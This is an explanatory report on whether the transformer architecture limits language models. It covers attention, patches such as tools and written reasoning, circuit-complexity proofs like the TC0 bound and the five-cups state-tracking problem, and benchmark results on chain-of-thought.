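# Whether the Transformer Architecture Limits What Language Models Can Achieve

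## How transformer language models work, and what counts as a patch

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Software repeats this prediction to produce answers, essays and computer programs one piece at a time. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

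Researchers disagree about what this design can achieve. Critics think it has built-in weaknesses that tools, written reasoning and other additions only hide. Others expect larger models and more additions to make such systems as competent as a skilled human, and think this has already happened in some fields. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in all areas. The two camps often talk about different things, since a failure can come from the network, its training or the software around it.

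### One token's path through the network

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The prompt "Paris is in", for example, might become three tokens, one for each word. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, a vector called its embedding. GPT-2's vectors had 768 numbers. Those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have 7,168, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The network also works in information about each token's position, because it would otherwise treat the prompt as an unordered collection of tokens.

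The vectors then enter the first layer, which has two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies each vector by three matrices and so obtains three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The entries of these matrices are among the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does. To update the position of "in", the layer compares the query of "in" with the key of every position it may draw on, and mixes their values according to how well they match. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

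Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores small, since very large scores would leave almost no training signal.

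This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Each key has four entries, so √dₖ is 2. The query of "in" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (2, 1, 1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "is" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "in". Multiplying the query's entries by the matching entries of each key and adding the products gives scores of 6, 2 and 4, which become 3, 1 and 2 after division by √dₖ. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing each by the total gives shares of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three values are (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the result for "in" is roughly (0.33, 1.58), with two thirds of the mixture coming from "Paris". A language model also prevents each position from drawing on later ones by setting those scores to minus infinity, so "Paris", which comes first, can draw only on itself. A real layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel,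 each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight per layer.

The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. In the 2017 design, it expands the position's vector x from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. The formula is max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The layer adds the output of each part to that part's input. The next layer does the same with different weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights, but it divides its feed-forward parts into many "experts" and sends each token through a few of them, so only 49 billion weights act on each token.

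After the last layer, the network converts the final vector for "in" into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, such as 0.8 for "France", 0.05 for "the", and tiny amounts for thousands of others. The software picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "France", it runs the network again on "Paris is in France". The chosen token is the only new information the network receives in the next run.

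Two properties of this procedure come up in nearly every criticism. First, the number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of steps to produce the next token whether the question is easy or hard. Vaswani and colleagues presented this as a strength. Recurrent networks, the older design, process a text in order, one token at a time, while an attention layer processes all positions at once and makes good use of parallel chips. Second, attention compares every position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

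### Training, fixed weights and the context window

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. The network predicts the next token throughout a huge collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Because no position can use information from later ones, a text of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand predictions in a single pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens.

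After this initial training, DeepSeek's engineers made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first imitated good examples, then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Finally, the engineers trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer however improbable the wording that led to it, so when critics say that language models "just predict the next token", as they often do, they describe the output accurately but leave out part of the training.

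Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Anything it picks up from a user exists only as text in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens and DeepSeek-V4's holds a million. When the conversation ends, the network is unchanged. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that one could therefore deny that these models "learn" in the sense that animals do.

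### Where patches act

In this report, a patch is anything engineers add to a transformer language model to make up for a weakness. Patches act in four places.

| Where the patch acts | Examples | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's output | Written reasoning: intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer | Weights and design |
| Around the model | Calculators and code interpreters, document search, memory files, checkers, teams of models | Weights and design |
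| On the weights | Training on worked examples, reinforcement learning | Design |
| On the design | Cheaper forms of attention, layers that run several times, built-in memory | Often the basic routine of predicting tokens |

Written reasoning works because of the loop described above. Each token the model writes takes another pass through all the layers, so writing a thousand tokens before answering gives it a thousand more passes. Patches around the model depend on a harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. A checker is a program or procedure that reliably determines whether an answer is right, such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs line by line.

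*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives an example of patching the weights. For the largest model, its developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts for search, tool use, scientific reasoning, declining to answer and other skills, then merged them into one set of weights. Changes to the design can be modest. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) studies a coding model that can send text through the same 14 layers up to four times, which adds computation but no weights. DeepSeek-V4 compresses the stored keys and values of earlier text. With a million tokens in the window, it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

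In practice these patches depend on one another. A code interpreter helps little if the model calls it at the wrong moment, so developers train models to use tools. They also use reinforcement learning to improve written reasoning. Hardly anyone now uses a transformer without patches, and a score credited to "the model" usually reflects the transformer and its patches together. The definition of a transformer is also loose. DeepSeek's engineers changed the attention mechanism and the connections between layers, and still describe the result as a transformer.

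### What "limit" can mean

People who say that a transformer cannot do something may mean any of three things.

They may mean that no setting of the weights would let the network do the task. This is a claim about expressivity, which concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. As a trivial example, no choice of weights lets GPT-2 use a sentence 2,000 tokens back, because that sentence never enters the network. Researchers can prove limits of this kind mathematically, and more training of the same network cannot remove them. But a proof covers only the system it describes, and adding a tool or a page of written reasoning creates a different system.

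A second possibility is that suitable weights exist but training does not reach them. The evidence for this comes from experiments, and a new training method may overturn the conclusion.

The third is that training does find a solution, but requires too much data, computation or money. The LessWrong post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* explains this with a parable about sorting. Insertion sort, which puts items into place one by one, can sort a list of any length, so a sceptic who says it can't sort a million items is wrong. But the number of steps it takes grows with the square of the list's length N, whereas better methods need about N log N steps. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps against 20 million. For a billion items, insertion sort needs more than 30 million times as many steps as the better methods. On this view, sceptics about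 language models have repeatedly been wrong about particular tasks but may still be right that the approach is too inefficient to reach generality.

In the LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the pseudonymous writer Egg Syntax (2024) asks three practical questions about general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thought and the ability to apply it in new situations. Is language models' apparent weakness in general reasoning real? If it is, will scale fix it, or is it fundamental? If it is fundamental, can scaffolding (another word for the harness) and tools overcome it?

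The answers depend on the kind of limit. If no setting of the weights would let the model do the task, longer training won't help, and a tool may be the obvious remedy. If a suitable setting exists but training misses it, more or better training might find it. If the obstacle is cost, scaling works for as long as someone pays for it. Tools also take time and computation because, as *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out, a model has to write a request, wait, and read the reply, which takes many passes through the network.

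In June 2024 the post cited puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. The models of the time did badly on them, and failed almost completely once researchers disguised the wording. The post conceded that some of the disguised versions would be close to incomprehensible to a person, so even the first question had no clear answer. Later that year OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to write out its reasoning, did much better on both versions, and Egg Syntax added a note that this should move readers significantly towards thinking language models capable of general reasoning. The improvement came from written reasoning and the training behind it, which is neither "scale" in the sense of a bigger pretraining run nor "scaffolding" in the sense of outside software.

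A patch removes a limit, rather than masking it, if the model still succeeds as problems get longer, less familiar or harder to check. A better score alone is not enough to show this.

Suppose, for example, that a model often gets products of four-digit numbers wrong. Its developers could train it on many more worked four-digit products, and its score would probably rise. If it then fails on forty-digit numbers, the training has masked the weakness. A calculator handles both, so it removes the limit on length for the combined system, although the network's own arithmetic is no better. The calculator does not help if the model fails to recognise that an unfamiliar problem calls for multiplication. A system with a reliable checker can also make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that passes, but it loses this advantage when the task is a legal argument or a business plan. The test is a matter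 of degree, since people also make more mistakes on longer tasks, and a slow decline means something quite different from a collapse.

### The arguments on each side

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who now runs a company that is developing a different kind of system. LeCun's case, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, has three premises. Human-level intelligence needs an intuitive grasp of the physical world, good enough to predict the consequences of actions. Text contains too little of that world. And the method of predicting the next item works for language, which comes in discrete units, but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. From these LeCun concludes that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. (A separate argument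 of LeCun's concerns errors that build up over long outputs.)

LeCun repeated the calculation behind the second premise in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, which at about three bytes each is close to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes.

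The arithmetic is correct, but it is weaker evidence than LeCun takes it to be. It counts bytes, and much of what the eye receives each second repeats the second before, while text is already condensed. People born blind receive none of those 100 terabytes and still reach human-level intelligence. The argument also concerns training on text, but transformers can process images and video too. The first premise has better support than the arithmetic. In a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) observes that text leaves out the mundane knowledge everyone takes for granted, and that passive watching does not teach a system how to act. In the same chapter, however, it describes having a body as sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

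LeCun also grants that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language itself supports the reasoning. His position is therefore compatible with models matching skilled humans at a good deal of office work. The disagreement about such work is largely over what would count as success.

Other critics focus on novelty. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known set of visual puzzles, argues that language models match new problems against the vast number they have already seen and cannot solve truly new ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. Their shared argument is roughly that models owe their scores mainly to stored patterns, while real work keeps producing cases that no stored pattern fits. On this view, scale adds more patterns but not the ability to devise new methods,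 and tools and harnesses help only with the weaknesses their designers foresaw. The argument depends most on the claim about scale. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* distinguishes a strong version, in which models only memorise, from a more believable one, in which they memorise too much and learn too little from the problem in front of them.

The heads of two leading AI companies take the other side. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it could arrive as early as 2026, as Fortune (2025) reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that performance has risen steadily with model size and computation, and that many of the remaining failures come from "hobbling", meaning that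 people use a capable model clumsily, which tools and further training correct. If both trends continue, he argued, AI will be able to do the work of a researcher or engineer within a few years.

Supporters also point out that, as recently as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* lists this failed prediction among the reasons to distrust any claim that such models can never do a particular thing.

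These are inductions from past success, and they can fail. *Transformer* found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling was about to stop working, which is a reason to expect more progress, though not necessarily in every direction. The scaling side may not need that much. A commenter on the post about sorting suggested that models need only become good enough to help researchers fix the models' remaining flaws. That threshold is much lower than full generality, but another commenter replied that such a model would have to come up with new designs, not merely write code faster.

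Several prominent people belong to neither camp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026), but he still leads development of one of the main families of language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose earlier work helped show the power of scale, now thinks the field has returned to an "age of research".

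### People use tools too

One reply to the critics is that they hold models to a standard no person meets. Egg Syntax's example is tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions. The rules are easy to state, but a board three cells wide has 2,187 cells and 37,969 winning lines, and almost nobody could play on it without paper or a computer. People plan meetings with calendars, do their accounts with spreadsheets, and take most of their concepts from teachers, books and colleagues. A commenter on the post about sorting argued that a person invents a really new concept perhaps a few times in a lifetime. LeCun partly agrees. He calls humans "extremely specialised" and points to how bad they are at chess, route planning and solving equations.

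The reply works against the view that using a tool is cheating. A model with a code interpreter can reasonably be compared to a programmer with one. The comparison is less fair when engineers have built the harness for a particular test, broken the problem into steps and decided when to use each tool, because they have then done some of the reasoning themselves. People also invented their own tools and institutions, and can usually set a tool aside when it gives nonsense. The fairness of the comparison therefore depends on how general the tools are and who decides how to use them.

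### The AAAI survey

Reports of expert opinion on this subject often go back to one survey, which the AAAI published in March 2025 with the report mentioned above. Francesca Rossi, then the association's outgoing president, led the report, which covers 17 topics (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, 67% from academia and 53% from North America. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" could lead to AGI, 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*).

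Fortune took the result as support for LeCun, and the survey does show that most of these researchers doubted that scale alone would be enough. But the question was about "current AI approaches", which covers much more than language models, and it did not mention transformers. It was also unclear whether tools, written reasoning and reinforcement learning count as part of scaling up or as something new, so someone who expected a transformer with enough patches to reach AGI could have given either answer. In addition, AGI is a much higher standard than skilled work in a single field, and the survey is now more than a year and a half old.

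## A fixed number of steps per token, and what written reasoning adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add sequential steps. This matters when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

Suppose each line of a prompt names the next line to go to, and the question is where a reader who starts at line 1 will be after 100 jumps. A model with 61 layers that followed the chain at one jump per layer would run out of layers after 61 jumps. Extra work at earlier positions can't extend this limit, because each layer's result at any position depends only on results from the layer before. Every path from the prompt to the answer therefore passes through at most 61 layers.

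Many long chains have shortcuts, so this does not prove that they are impossible. One person adding up 1,024 numbers has to make 1,023 additions in a row. If enough helpers add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they need only ten rounds. An attention layer can average all the numbers in a single step. The limit therefore depends on which problems have a shortcut that fits into a fixed number of layers. Researchers have studied this using the theory of Boolean circuits, which is decades older than the transformer.

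### Circuits as a measure of parallel work

A Boolean circuit takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three classes that matter here, the size is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

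- **AC0:** the depth is constant, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- **TC0:** the depth is constant, and the circuit may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1:** each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so every doubling of the input adds a fixed number of levels.

Counting separates AC0 from TC0. No family of AC0 circuits can tell whether most of its input bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is even. TC0 circuits can do both easily because they have majority gates. They can also add up long lists of numbers and multiply or divide numbers with many digits. NC1 contains everything in TC0. Two larger classes are L and P. L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough to keep track of a few places in the input.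 P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 but have not proved it. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Because P contains NC1, a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also have shown that TC0 does not equal P.

### What one pass cannot do

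The earliest proof of a limit concerns a simplified transformer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied "hard" attention, in which each head takes its information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that such a network, with a fixed number of layers and heads, cannot match brackets or compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. (Parity has a use in language, since it determines whether a stack of nested negations amounts to a yes or a no.)

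The proof first sets a small share of the bits to values that receive high attention scores. The heads in each layer then attend to those bits, so the output depends on only a few of the others, however long the string is. In a long enough string, at least one of the other bits has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

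This argument rests on no unproved assumption, but it has little bearing on the models people use. Real transformers mix information from many positions, so they can count, and Hahn's results for that kind of attention are weaker and need extra conditions. Parity is in TC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which a single layer was enough to learn parity.

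In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) came much closer to real models. They allowed ordinary attention, and their main assumption was that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. A value can then record a position in the prompt but not the whole prompt. They proved that TC0 circuits can simulate every transformer of this kind. They built a small circuit for each operation within a layer, using majority gates for the averaging in attention, and joined these circuits together. The total depth is constant because the number of layers is constant.

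Later work considered both higher and lower precision. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to far more precision than anyone uses. Li and colleagues assumed fixed precision, as on real chips, with rounding after every addition. Under that assumption, a single pass stays within AC0, so the model cannot count once inputs are long enough.

The TC0 bound is proved, but showing that any particular problem lies outside TC0 requires a further assumption. If TC0 is smaller than P, then no transformer of the kind that Merrill and Sabharwal studied can solve all systems of linear equations in one pass, or decide in every case whether a string fits a grammar given in the prompt. They speculate that any design that processes text in parallel to the same degree would face similar limits. This parallelism is the transformer's main advantage, because it makes training on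 a huge scale affordable. They also note that the bound rules out exact answers only on large enough inputs, and that it does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

### Looking up one fact to find another

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition, a less abstract problem than those above and closer to ordinary use. In function composition, the answer to one lookup determines the next. For example, a prompt might state who Frédéric Chopin's father was and, separately, when that man was born, then ask for the birth date of Chopin's father. They proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably once the lists of facts are long enough.

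In the proof, a prompt is divided among three people. Grace has a list of n people and their mothers, Faye has a list of the n mothers and their professions, and Xavier has the question, which asks for the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send a message to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends the name of John's mother. Faye does not know which name matters, so she has to describe her whole list. If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two lists lead to the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which one she has.

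Faye can send only a short message through an attention layer. The result at the question's position is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. For each head, Faye's part of the prompt contributes a partial sum of the weighted values, which is a vector of d numbers, and a partial total of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail.

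For a layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message is 8,320 bits long, and the limit starts to apply at about 850 people. With 2,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer answers at least 21% of random questions incorrectly.

This proof needs no unproved assumption either, but it covers only one layer. With two layers, the first could find the mother's name and the second could use it to look up her profession. For deeper networks, Peng and colleagues used a different argument. A transformer's computation needs only logarithmic memory, so it falls in L, the class of problems solvable with that much memory. If L is smaller than NL, the class of problems solvable with the same memory plus lucky guesses, then no transformer that answers at once can tell in every case whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If L is smaller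 than P, such a transformer also cannot evaluate every logic circuit described in the prompt. Both assumptions are unproved, as is the separate one about TC0 and NC1.

Peng and colleagues think this largely explains why models do badly at long multiplication and logic puzzles. The explanation is doubtful for multiplication. GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit products right in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. But multiplication is in TC0 and four-digit numbers are short, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that multiplies them in one pass. GPT-4's failure probably came from what it had learned.

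In December 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu removed the unproved assumptions in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They considered a chain of L lookups, each of which uses the result of the one before. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot complete the chain if it is too small for the length of the prompt, while a small transformer with L + 1 layers can. In the hard cases, the longest lists come first and the question comes last. A position cannot draw on later ones, so the computation at the positions that hold most of the information cannot depend on the question.

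The theorem is unconditional, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any in real use. For a network with L layers and a prompt of n tokens, it guarantees failure only if the number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number (Hdp) is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers, the number of tokens in the shortest such prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits.

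Chen and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can complete the same chain if it can write down L intermediate results. Quanta Magazine therefore went too far when it concluded from their work that some problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". Peng is more careful in the article, saying that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that for any given size there are still larger problems it can't solve.

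### Five cups

Tracking a series of changes is perhaps the clearest example of a task that can require more steps than one pass provides. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list swaps two of them.

| Swap the cups in places | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| 2 and 3 | C B E A D |

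A model that has to name the final row immediately receives the swaps but not the right-hand column. Counting how often each swap occurs does not help, because their order matters. If the first two swaps were made in the opposite order, the row after them would be E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

A faster way is to combine the swaps in pairs, just as the helpers added numbers in pairs. The first two swaps make one rearrangement, the next two make another, and these rearrangements are then combined in the same way. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in NC1.

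A transformer needs a shortcut with a constant number of rounds, and here a theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 comes in. Barrington showed that combining rearrangements of five objects is "complete" for NC1, meaning that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of such rearrangements. Swaps are enough to express them, since any rearrangement is a series of two-element swaps, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes. A constant-depth circuit for the cups would therefore provide one for everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If they differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer within Merrill and Sabharwal's bound can name the final row in one pass for lists of every length, however well its developers train it. (With three or four cups the order matters too, but constant-depth shortcuts exist.)

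If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the argument about the cups would fail, but the proofs by Hahn and by Chen and colleagues would still hold.

The same difficulty arises in more familiar tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves is just as hard, if each move gives only the squares where a piece starts and ends. The proof encodes rearrangements of five objects as chess moves, which are all legal except that the repeated positions would technically lead to a draw. Tracking the values of variables through a computer program is a similar task.

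The difficulty disappears if the model can write out the right-hand column. Each row depends only on the row before it and the next swap, so producing it takes the same small operation at the thousandth swap as at the first. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, which Li and colleagues describe as resetting its depth to zero, so the next step can use the whole stack of layers again.

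Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, but even shallow networks solved the task when they wrote out the steps. Written steps also supply more training data, so the researchers included a control in which the network learned to predict the same intermediate rows but could not read them back. This network still failed on the five objects, so the improvement came from feeding the steps back in.

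### How much the number of written steps matters

Beyond the cups problem, general theorems relate how much a transformer writes to the range of problems it can solve. These theorems compare the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape one step at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

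Each token records one move of the simulated Turing machine, so the text is a complete log. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the network adds up the past moves to get the current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a network that writes t steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, so t written steps can't solve problems that require much more time than that.

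| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 | Parity, adding a list of numbers |
| About log n | Nothing outside L | No known problem that needs them |
| About n | At least every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states | The five cups, which have 120 possible rows |
| About n² | At least some problems about networks of links | Whether one-way links connect two points |
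| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Systems of linear equations |

The row for log n shows that a few words of reasoning add almost nothing. Li and colleagues give a tighter bound for this case and explain why. There are so few possible texts of that length that a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, so the model generally stays within TC0. The last row gives the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with no limit on its written reasoning can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

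In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved that allowing slightly more steps of written reasoning makes new problems solvable. This holds whenever an allowance of at least n steps is raised to a power above 1. For example, some problems can't be solved with a number of steps proportional to n but can be solved with n^1.01 steps.

Earlier simulations between transformers and Turing machines showed this only for very large increases, from r to r⁹. Le and colleagues proved it for smaller increases using padding, which lengthens the input with dummy symbols so that the same number of steps is a smaller allowance relative to the input's length. Their proof relies on no unproved assumptions. It implies that no fixed allowance, such as n² steps, is enough to solve every problem in P, but it has no bearing on whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

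All these results depend on details of the mathematical model. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how vectors are rescaled between layers, and precision again grows with the length of the text. Under other assumptions, written steps can be nearly useless. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original two-part transformer with fixed precision and no information about the order of the tokens. Its output either stops or ends up repeating a sequence of distinct tokens, and it can recognise little more than how often each token occurs in the input, up to some maximum.

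Information about position seems to make much of the difference. Li and colleagues also fixed the precision, but they gave every position its own label, which requires vectors that grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. With polynomially many written steps, their transformers could solve every problem in P.

The theorems also concern only what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Haotian Ye, who co-wrote another early proof about written reasoning, warned in the Quanta Magazine article that real models may fall short of this because training may not find such weights.

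### More layers instead of more tokens

Adding layers also gives a transformer more steps in sequence, without written reasoning. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. This is enough to track any fixed number of states, including the rows of cups, and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do neither for inputs of every length. In the paper's experiments, the depth needed to learn state tracking closely matched the depth the theory required.

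Because logarithms grow so slowly, this result also makes the impossibility proofs less important in practice. Suppose each round of combining swaps in pairs took four layers. A model with 61 layers would have room for 15 rounds, enough for 32,768 swaps in one pass. The theorem about the cups would still be true, because longer lists exist, but few users would supply one. If a model of that size loses track after 20 swaps, the number of layers is probably not the reason.

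Designs that run the same layers repeatedly use this idea.

### A test on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush (2026) tested whether a shortage of sequential steps shows up in common language model tests. The study used the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5 and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1. All three are open models from 2024 that don't reason at length unless asked to. Each model answered 800 questions from four benchmarks and attempted all 164 tasks in HumanEval, which require writing short Python functions.

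In one condition, the models had to answer directly, in at most 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for the harder mathematics and 256 for code. In the other, they reasoned step by step in up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without written reasoning and then with it.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
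| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning raised mathematics scores by 54 to 68 percentage points and made little difference on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had predicted that it would hurt performance on those two benchmarks, where most questions require recalling a fact, but it did not.

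Comparing problems within a benchmark is more informative. Kurtulush sorted the MATH problems by how many equations they involved, as a rough measure of how many steps they take. When Qwen 32B answered directly, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. GSM8K showed the same pattern, although only 14 of its problems were in the group with the most equations.

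When Kurtulush repeated the test on versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points. Memorised answers therefore do not explain the gap in arithmetic.

The results are consistent with the idea that hard problems need more steps in sequence, but they do not show that the models reached the limit in the theorems. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and even the smallest of the three models has 28 layers. The theorems do not rule out a network of that depth doing eight steps of arithmetic in one pass, so these models had probably not learned how. Kurtulush also concedes that the two conditions differ in total computation, and that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. The flat scores on MMLU and ARC are also hard to interpret, since the models may have seen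 those questions in training.

Written reasoning clearly did harm in only one case, lowering Qwen 7B's score on HumanEval by 28.7 points. Kurtulush offers no explanation. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens of code, and writing code is itself a kind of step-by-step work, so the test compared writing a program straight away with discussing it first. When writing straight away, the 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by 12 points, which suggests that the format of the answers affected the scores.

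However, written reasoning has a general drawback. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that an error in an early step can cause errors in later ones, and that under some conditions the resulting error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### The price in tokens

Without written reasoning, a transformer can take only a limited number of sequential steps per token, though at practical lengths this may matter less than training does. Written reasoning removes the limit in principle, but the computation required can still be impractical. The theorems allow the number of steps to grow as any fixed power of the prompt length n, yet n² steps for a prompt of 10,000 tokens means writing 100 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves consider polynomially many passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice.

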